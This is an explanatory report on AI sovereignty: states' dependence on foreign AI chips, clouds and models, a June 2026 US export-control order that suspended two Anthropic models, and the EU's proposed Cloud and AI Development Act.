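# AI sovereignty risk: dependence of states on foreign AI models and cloud providers

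## How states come to depend on foreign AI suppliers

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to keep using and steering the AI it relies on when a foreign supplier or a foreign government objects. The subject matters because public services and businesses in most countries have begun to rely on AI from a handful of companies, most of them American. In June 2026 the worry stopped being hypothetical: a US order took two frontier models offline for users everywhere. (A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time.)

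People use the term "AI sovereignty" loosely, and the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) notes that there is no global consensus on what it covers. People most often confuse it with self-sufficiency, where a country makes every component at home. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) calls that "a practically impossible feat". Even the United States and China depend on foreign chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A state can buy nearly everything abroad and still have a fair amount of sovereignty if it keeps fallback systems and can change suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* describes this as the "softer" notion of sovereignty and warns that it may create a false sense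 of security, because the vendors keep the leverage. That warning seems fair, and a state can test its own position by asking, for each thing it buys, what would still work if the seller refused to supply it.

Data protection is a separate issue from dependence on foreign AI suppliers. Some of the earliest ideas of digital sovereignty concerned control over data flows, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), and many governments still think of sovereignty as keeping citizens' data in the country and under its law. But a health ministry that stores every patient record domestically, under the strictest privacy law, can still lose overnight the foreign model that summarises those records. A state with its own chips and models could also protect its citizens' privacy badly.

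### The layers of supply

The bottom layer is the specialised chips that train and run AI models. *AI chip production*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips designed by Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Chips from Google and Amazon make up much of the rest. All three companies are American, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of their chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A country that lost access to American chips therefore could not buy the same amount of computing power from China.

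Few governments own much compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Most other users rent compute from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies. In the wider cloud market, which includes ordinary storage and servers as well as AI, Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Alibaba, the largest supplier from outside the United States, had 4%.

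Figures for who owns AI compute are often confused with figures for where it is located. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, say that the two countries control about 90%. Part of the gap probably comes from American-owned data centres abroad, such as a Microsoft data centre in Sweden. Ownership tends to matter more than location for sovereignty, because the owner is the one a government can give orders to.

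In the same index, the fifty top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built) all come from the United States or China. The best-known American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mainly sell hosted access to their strongest models, which run on the supplier's or a cloud provider's computers and are used over the internet. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released prominent open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own machines.

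The updates and support layer includes security patches, driver software, spare parts and help from engineers. It has little market of its own, so it has no separate market share. Nvidia supplies the drivers for its chips and Amazon maintains the machines in its cloud, so roughly the same percentages apply here as for chips and cloud.

### How fast each layer fails

Suppose the US government forbids American companies to serve a country that has no frontier AI developer. A hospital there uses a hosted American model to draft discharge letters and keeps its patient records in a hyperscaler's data centre. It also has a few servers on site with Nvidia chips, which run X-ray software and a small open-weight model that translates for patients who don't speak the local language.

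If a government orders a foreign supplier to withdraw its hosted AI model, a hospital that uses the model to write letters loses it at once, because the model runs on the supplier's side and the supplier only has to reject the next request. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the customer usually has no contractual remedy for a withdrawal ordered by a government. Doctors can go back to typing the letters, but losing access to patient records is dangerous. If the order also covers cloud accounts, staff can no longer look up allergies and doses unless the hospital keeps a copy elsewhere. This is true even when the data centre is in the same city, if the company that runs it must obey the order.

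The X-ray software on the hospital's basement server keeps working immediately after the cutoff because the hospital owns the chips, and they need no permission to run. Problems come later. A board may burn out when nobody will sell a replacement, or researchers may publish a security flaw that is never patched, forcing the IT department to take the server off the network or leave it open to attack. Some installed software must also periodically renew a licence or password with its supplier, which makes it partly a hosted service and means it can stop much sooner. How many years the server would last depends on spare parts, staff skill and luck, so any precise figure would be a guess.

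The hospital can keep using the translation model the longest, as long as it has hardware to run it on, because the model is a file on a disk that its maker cannot take back. The model has no information about drugs approved after its training, though staff can partly make up for that by giving it newer documents or training it further. It is also less capable than the leading models from the start. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Moonshot AI's new open-weight model, Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The test covered only hacking, and the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, but the result is relevant to a hospital that has to defend itself against attackers with better tools.

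The largest open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of eighteen Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. The hospital will have to run a much smaller and weaker model in its basement. A state that wants open-weight models as insurance therefore needs machines to run them as well as copies of the models, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise it to hold both in advance rather than trust that a download site will stay open. Even then, the state has no claim on the next version, which is one reason Chatham House, the London policy institute, also counts reliance on foreign open models as a possible dependence.

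### Four harms

The hospital experiences a cut-off, the loss of a service because a supplier or its government stops it. The June 2026 order caused a real cut-off.

A government can also get its way just by threatening a cut-off. During the Ukraine crisis that began in 2014, Western politicians talked of shutting Russia out of SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send payment instructions. They did not do so at the time, but the talk alone led the head of VTB, a major Russian bank, to warn of countries "on the verge of war", as Farrell and Newman recount in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). Such threats can also fail, and Russia responded to this one with defiance and a search for alternatives.

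Dependence weakens a state's bargaining power even when nobody makes a threat. Suppose a tax office has built its fraud checks on one hyperscaler's tools, and the price rises by a third at renewal. Moving elsewhere would take two years, so the office pays. Something similar can happen between governments. A finance ministry might drop a plan to tax foreign technology companies because its own departments rely on those companies' servers. This harm is the hardest of the four to measure, since there is usually no record of demands that ministers decided not to make. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that states will respond by seeking their own leverage, such as critical minerals or cheap energy for data centres.

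The remaining harm comes from a single point of failure, where many services stop together because they all depend on one component. This can happen without hostile intent, as it did at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. The fault was in software at its Northern Virginia data centres that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to two copies of the program that updates the address records. AWS runs several copies as a precaution against failure. One copy fell far behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. A second copy, which was clearing out old sets at that moment, then deleted the set that the first had just written. This left the database's address blank, and engineers had to intervene manually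 because the automation could not repair it.

Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half because the system that manages its physical servers had meanwhile been overwhelmed by a backlog. Servers that were already running stayed up, but for hours customers could not start new ones. Some customers in other regions could not log in to manage their systems. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, an Amazon data-analysis service, could not run queries with their normal credentials in any region, because the service looked up user groups in Virginia. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps worldwide went down. A government office abroad could have been locked out that Monday even if it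 kept its data at home and had no dispute with the United States.

### Hubs, law and the cost of using them

Most writers on the subject now use a theory developed by two political scientists, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that economic networks grow lopsided because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, and large participants get cheaper and better as they grow. Eventually, most traffic passes through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman call this weaponised interdependence. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), defines it by its purpose of gaining a bargaining advantage, so his definition includes quiet pressure as well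 as open cut-offs.

To exploit a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owner. Farrell and Newman use this condition to explain why, in 2019, the United States could collect enormous amounts of information from internet companies on its soil but had no legal means of ordering them to shut other countries out. In finance, it could do both. The June 2026 order indicates that the United States can now order AI companies to shut other countries out as well.

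The US government's legal power over foreign users of American technology comes mainly from three bodies of law. Export controls, the basis for US restrictions on advanced chips, require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreigners. Sanctions forbid dealings with named countries, companies or people. They can also penalise foreign firms with no presence in the United States, as many of the measures that Washington reimposed on Iran in 2018 did. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, even when the data is stored abroad. Unlike export controls and sanctions, the CLOUD Act cannot be used to cut off supply.

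The main objection to this argument is that a government that uses a hub as a weapon drives customers away, so doing it often would be foolish. Farrell and Newman accept much of this. They note that after the United States barred the Chinese firm ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government seems to have rethought its whole reliance on foreign chips, and they quote Vladimir Putin's remark that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Satellite navigation is perhaps the best precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of losing access was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

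Exit on that scale takes many years, which is too slow for a hospital that needs its records within days. Market share also shows little sign of exit so far. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 62% of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025 and 61% a year later, according to the figures Haranas gives. Cloud contracts often run for years, so customers who became worried in June 2026 may not have left yet. A government that moves everything to one domestic provider escapes foreign orders but still has a single point of failure.

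## The US order that took two frontier models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to pull AI models off the market for the first time. The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI in cyberdefence.

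### From the order to the return

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the two models to a foreign person anywhere in the world. A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and any organisation incorporated abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce gave the company ninety minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

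The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The models also disappeared from the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many businesses buy them. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers whose software could switch to an older model therefore lost some quality but not the whole service. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

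The government has not published its evidence, but officials reportedly feared that a way around Fable 5's safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon, would give users access to dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and fixable, and that it exposed no abilities unique to the new model. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, and The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading. If these critics were right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

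Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, though the cloud companies' customers had to wait longer.

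In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its new models and a share of its computing power. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with US interests. Apparently, nobody had asked about the interests of foreign customers.

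### Is a foreigner's prompt an export?

Commerce had never before treated the use of a hosted model as an export. When a lawyer in Lyon sends Fable 5 a question, a computer in Virginia runs the model and sends back text. The trained parameters, which are the model itself, never leave the data centre. A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle can use the model the same way. Because the engineer is already in the United States, Commerce needs the deemed-export rule to control that access. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

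*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds that the deemed-export rule fits hosted models badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as a release of a technology, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its parameters, architecture or source code. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it.

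BIS itself said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. Those opinions were still on its website when the order went out. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

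The government also has a case. The export attorney Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology. If officials believe a flaw could give foreigners hacking abilities, it is cautious to stop access before settling the technical details. Commerce might also point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese labs doing this. Distillation does make access look more like a transfer of technology, but the argument is much stronger against a lab sending millions of questions than against an individual user, such as a lawyer in Lyon.

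Another theory, from law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a controlled item. However, the letter required a licence for the models, not for particular answers, and it didn't identify any such item.

The order's breadth is hard to justify under the two provisions it cited. One lets Commerce require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern such as Russia and China. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for using the first provision, but finds no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in every country.

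Legion LegalTech, a small American company based in San Jose, builds software for attorneys on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the government over the order in Washington, DC, on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded what the export-control statute allows. Legion also argues that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

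No ruling in the case is publicly known as of early December 2026. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and US courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in effect. The legal question may well stay open until there is another order.

Even a win for Legion would only partly reassure foreign governments. The Treasury could still use sanctions, which already bar American firms from providing certain cloud services to Russia, though an exemption for "informational materials" might protect a service that produces text. Courts are also slow. Anthropic had to decide what to do within ninety minutes, and the episode was over before a judge had settled anything.

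### Access by permission

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed the much softer Executive Order 14409. It asks developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new system before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 expressly disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the voluntary framework.

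The June cut-off made the framework look less voluntary, because a company that refuses a request for early access now knows that Commerce may have a harsher option. The company also cannot easily tell when it is at risk. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that classified tests decide which models the framework covers, and that Commerce negotiated Anthropic's release from the controls in private. The next company therefore has no public standard to plan around, and foreign customers have even less information.

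On 26 June, the day of Commerce's second letter to Anthropic, another developer announced that it was holding back the wide release of its new models at the government's request. It would first release them to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. No export licence was involved, so a customer like Legion had no formal order to challenge. An informal request like this could delay a foreign ministry's access to the newest model as much as a legal ban could.

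Allied governments responded mainly by asking for access to be restored. At the G7, leaders reportedly discussed a channel that would restore it for vetted allies and companies, and EU officials later made a similar request. The European Commission also raised the matter directly with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic, the supplier, could not restore the EU's access without the US government's consent.

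The EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for AI and chips, the same month. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites European press reports that France was among the loudest critics and that the Commission confirmed the declaration was not legally binding. Global Times has its own reasons to emphasize European unease, but a non-binding declaration cannot give the EU an enforceable right to American models.

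ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Mythos 5 until September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The delay lasted far longer than the widely reported nineteen-day outage, and it left ENISA without a tool over the summer that selected American defenders already had. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to Washington and how much to Anthropic's own caution about a powerful hacking tool.

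### Was it a "kill switch"?

Many European politicians immediately saw the order as a sign of the danger of depending on foreign technology. Philippe Latombe, a French MP, called it a clear case of a "kill switch", meaning the power to disable another country's systems from afar. Bruno Retailleau, on the French right, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the order had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears.

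The term was already in use in Brussels. Nine days before the order, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, presented a package that included CADA, the proposed EU law on cloud and AI. At the presentation, she said the aim for Europe's critical systems should be that "nobody has a kill switch".

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks the politicians misread the episode. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis explains that the government seems to have had no quick legal way to make a company withdraw a model from the domestic market. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes substantially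 from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall an AI model the way a regulator recalls a drug. Export controls were available immediately, but they can only distinguish between users by whether they are foreign.

This is a convincing case that Washington was not targeting Europe. A government trying to pressure Paris or Berlin would be unlikely to begin by asking for the product's removal in the United States. Other motives remain possible. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the two sides were already in court. Christakis allows that this dispute may have played a part, but that would make Anthropic the target rather than its foreign users.

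His explanation isn't entirely reassuring for those bystanders. If the fastest tool for withdrawing a dangerous model works only on foreigners, they will be the first to lose access whenever the US government becomes alarmed. In June they had some accidental protection, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign and American customers lost the models too. That protection may not last, because Greenberg Traurig is already advising companies to identify which users are foreign nationals, and a supplier with reliable nationality checks could obey the next order without inconveniencing many Americans.

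To use a cut-off as pressure on another state, the US government would have to make a demand, hurt the target more than it hurt American companies, and be believed when it promised to restore access. The June order came with no demand on any foreign government. It harmed an American developer and American customers, which is why CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the "blunt kill switch boomeranged". Users could also switch to Chinese models, which reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A threat to withhold Fable 5 would therefore be fairly weak, but a threat to withhold Mythos 5 from a country under cyberattack might be quite strong.

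A case involving the International Criminal Court is better evidence for targeted cut-offs than the June order. After the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost access to an email account hosted by Microsoft. The company told the British Parliament that the court had made the decision. It later corrected that testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose the service entirely. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) contrasts this case with the June order, which named no target and was closer to withdrawing a product from foreign markets. Blocking one institution is also technically simple, since the supplier knows whose account it is.

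It is harder to judge how often the US government would order such a cut-off. The French AI and Digital Council considers large-scale or lasting cut-offs unlikely for ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting, but notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order. The risk to governments in any given year is probably low, but a cut-off would be very damaging if their hospitals or tax offices depend on the service.

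Those hospitals need a fallback whether a model goes offline for nineteen days because of a misjudged security report or is withdrawn in a trade dispute. Washington's motives matter mainly for diplomacy and for guessing how long a cut-off will last. While the models were still offline, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued that reversing the order would not undo its effect, because every government had seen how easily a cut-off could happen.

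Chavez concludes that no American supplier can promise uninterrupted service, because a US order overrides any contract. Only the US government could make that promise. Chavez proposes that it cut off trusted partners only for specified reasons, normally after notice and a chance to fix the problem, and keep essential public services running even then. Satellite navigation provides a partial precedent. In 2007 the United States committed to building its future GPS satellites without the ability to deliberately degrade the civilian signal, which is a stronger assurance than a promise not to use that ability. It has made no comparable general commitment for cloud services or AI models.

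## The European Union's proposed law on cloud and AI

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the sanctioned International Criminal Court prosecutor, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, which could be true even if Khan lost his account. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

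The court could switch to open-source programs for email and documents, which have existed for decades. A public body that wants to leave an American cloud has fewer choices, and one that wants to replace an American frontier model has fewer still. In response, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026.

### A small share of a growing market

EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70%, and the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each, according to the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The report also estimates that the market will grow from about €70 billion in 2022 to over €200 billion in 2028. European providers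 could therefore almost triple their sales without gaining share.

According to the same assessment, American providers got ahead by growing early at home, helped by large government contracts such as the CIA's $600 million deal with Amazon in 2013. They could then spread the cost of data centres over many customers and sell everything from raw computing power to finished software. Most European providers served one country or one niche, and many telecoms companies ended up reselling American services. Customers who want to leave a hyperscaler face data-transfer fees, proprietary formats and long contracts.

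The Commission wants European providers to hold 30% of the cloud market by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. It also wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Capacity was about 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand. Each member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone", where authorities must decide on permits within twelve months.

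More data centres may not make Europe less dependent on American companies, which can also build in the zones. The European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028. If they fill most of the new buildings, Europe will control little of the added computing power.

### Four levels of assurance

CADA's rules on foreign control cover what the public sector buys. Within a year of the law's entry into force, every member state would have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as health, energy, justice and defence. EU institutions would have to do the same for their own work. For each activity, they would have to consider how sensitive the data is and the effects of unlawful foreign access or an interruption, then choose assurance level 2, 3 or 4 for the cloud service behind it. If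 the current service falls short, they would have up to twelve months to switch to one that meets the level. All other public bodies would need only level 1.

The requirements come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and the expected shares from the impact assessment.

| Level | Who may control the provider | Staff | Foreign-made software | Who checks | Expected share of public uses |
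|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies from most countries | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | No specific limits | The provider itself | 70% |
| 2 | Foreign companies, if they can show that their home government cannot interfere | In the EU | Allowed, if the provider blocks remote shut-off features and has a plan to replace it | Independent auditor | 20% |
| 3 | EU companies, or companies from countries the Commission approves | EU citizens in the EU | Same as level 2 | Independent auditor | 9% |
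| 4 | EU companies only | EU citizens in the EU | Allowed only if no foreign company controls its development and upkeep | Independent auditor, with a stricter cybersecurity certificate | 1% |

Level 1 mainly requires a provider to have an establishment in the EU and normally to keep its equipment and customers' data there. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so Chinese cloud companies would probably fail even level 1, while American ones should pass.

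Level 2 is the first to deal with cut-offs. A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented its home government from disrupting the service or reading customers' data, and that nobody can oblige it to apply foreign sanctions that European law does not recognise. The last condition closely matches the Khan case, and a company under US jurisdiction could probably not meet it alone. The Commission mainly has in mind joint ventures in which a European company owns the majority and runs an American company's software with European staff.

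At level 3, the rules generally exclude foreign control. The Commission can make an exception for a country that has no power to compel its cloud companies to disrupt a service and has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The June order was such a measure. The United States would probably have to change its laws to qualify, unless the Commission interpreted its conditions very generously.

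Level 4 adds control over the software, but no level covers hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on Nvidia chips. Leaving out hardware is defensible for the first months after a cut-off, but it does not address the supply of replacement chips.

The shares in the table are rough estimates. The Commission's staff derived them from talks with three public authorities, which represented about 200 contracting bodies, and checked them against practice in France, Poland and Italy. The shares count uses rather than money or people affected. By these estimates, the two strictest levels together would cover 10% of public uses, and the strictest alone 1%.

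The proposal was still going through the legislative process when the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) was last updated on 18 November. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before it becomes law. Both had asked for a proposal. Parliament's 2025 report on technological sovereignty called for a definition of "sovereign cloud", and in December 2025 the Council asked for common criteria to address the reach of foreign laws in highly critical uses. On its blog Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington says it expects the four levels to be among the most disputed points in the negotiations. Since the risk assessments and the moves to a new provider would each take up to a year, some ministries could stay with their present provider for about two years after the law enters into force.

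### An American model in Frankfurt

Suppose a justice ministry uses an American frontier model, hosted in a Frankfurt data centre, to summarise court files. A US government order like the one of June 2026 would still apply to the ministry, because it is a foreign person wherever the server is.

Whether CADA would have protected the ministry depends partly on whether its levels apply to the model or only to the cloud it runs on, and the definitions do not settle this. The duty to buy at a given level covers "cloud computing services". The proposal defines "AI system" separately and mentions it in a much weaker purchasing rule, under which European content could earn a bidder up to 15 of 120 points. The impact assessment also describes AI computing services as the computing resources on which AI runs, which suggests that the model itself is outside the rules. But the Parliament's briefing follows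 the EU agency ENISA in counting finished applications delivered over the internet as cloud services, and hosted models closely resemble these. The levels also cover software components, and a model may well count as one.

At level 1, the ministry loses the model under either reading, because that level has no requirements about foreign orders. It keeps its court files, since an order like June's covers only the model, not ordinary storage. Staff go back to reading the files themselves, or switch to an older model if the order doesn't cover it and someone has prepared the switch, which level 1 does not require.

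At level 2, the cloud service should keep running even under a broader order, if the auditor did the job properly. But if the rules cover only the cloud, the developer can still switch the model off. If they cover the model too, a developer that serves it from its own systems should never have passed the audit, because it cannot prevent its government from stopping the service. The arrangement most likely to keep running is a joint venture that holds its own copy of the model and operates it with European staff. The copy would still work technically, but the developer could no longer repair or update it, and the American partner might press for it to be switched off. This arrangement would also require American developers to hand over their most valuable asset, which they have little reason to do.

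Level 3 requires a European cloud provider, but users would still lose access to a model that the provider merely resells, because each request would go to the American developer, which would reject it. If the rules cover the model, they should forbid this arrangement for sensitive files, because the developer would be a foreign-controlled subcontractor. The European provider could still run a licensed copy itself, with a plan for replacing it. As at level 2, the copy would keep working after the order but slowly go out of date.

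If the rules cover the AI model as well as the cloud, a level 4 service would carry on as normal, because the ministry would already be using a European model, or perhaps an open-weight model that its provider can maintain without the original developer. Whether a Chinese open-weight model could qualify is unclear. The ministry would be more secure, but the model it used every day would be weaker than an American frontier model. If the rules cover only the cloud, even a level 4 ministry could lose its summaries that Friday.

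The proposal also lets a public body depart from the required level in exceptional cases, if it gives reasons and either no recognised service offers a reasonable alternative or compliance would be disproportionately expensive. A ministry that considers the newest American model irreplaceable could use this exception to keep it. The exception would then apply to the services that are hardest to replace, where a cut-off would do the most harm.

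### Too strict or too weak

CCIA, an industry group whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the law discriminatory. At levels 3 and 4, the law can disqualify a provider because of who owns it, however good its security is. According to the Parliament's briefing, the proposal's critics are mostly from outside the EU. Many of them therefore stand to lose sales, though that doesn't make them wrong.

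The Commission can reply that most public purchases would stay open to American companies. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement also allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public order. More importantly, ownership is a fairly good guide to the risk of a cut-off, because a company must obey orders from a government with jurisdiction over it, however good its security is. The guide is imperfect, since US sanctions can also put pressure on European companies that do business in America. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring providers to separate themselves from their foreign subsidiaries.

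In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and Kristina Irion (2026) criticize the law because they expect it to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public uses would stay at level 1 without any assessment of foreign access or disruption, and level 2 would still allow "sovereign" services built with American hyperscalers. They also warn that the levels could become a ceiling, because an authority outside the public-order fields might not be able to demand more than level 1.

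The proposal's preamble supports part of their case by stating that European versions of existing cloud services do not solve the core problem of foreign laws and possible disruption. Some of those services can still qualify for Level 2, but only after an audit that may be demanding.

In the Commission's defence, a helpdesk or a stock list can probably go without its cloud for two weeks, and making every public body buy European at once would require services that do not yet exist. But the Commission's own example, a fictitious water company, also classes payroll, billing and accounting as non-critical. Two weeks without billing would be a nuisance for one water company, but a single order that stopped billing and payroll at thousands of public bodies would cause a national emergency. The proposal asks states to assess their activities one by one, which can easily miss the harm from losing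 them all at once.

Warso and Irion recommend removing the public-order threshold or at least defining it broadly. This would bring more services under the stricter levels, but it would also weaken the EU's legal answer to CCIA, because the trade-law exception depends on public order. A broad definition seems safer. They also propose making several suppliers the default. This avoids the trade-law problem because it doesn't restrict suppliers by nationality, and it would also help against accidental failures such as Amazon's in October 2025.

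### Trade, build or join

CADA mostly concerns where Europe's public bodies rent computing. It deals much less with how Europe should get frontier models, a question on which European and American writers recommend very different strategies.

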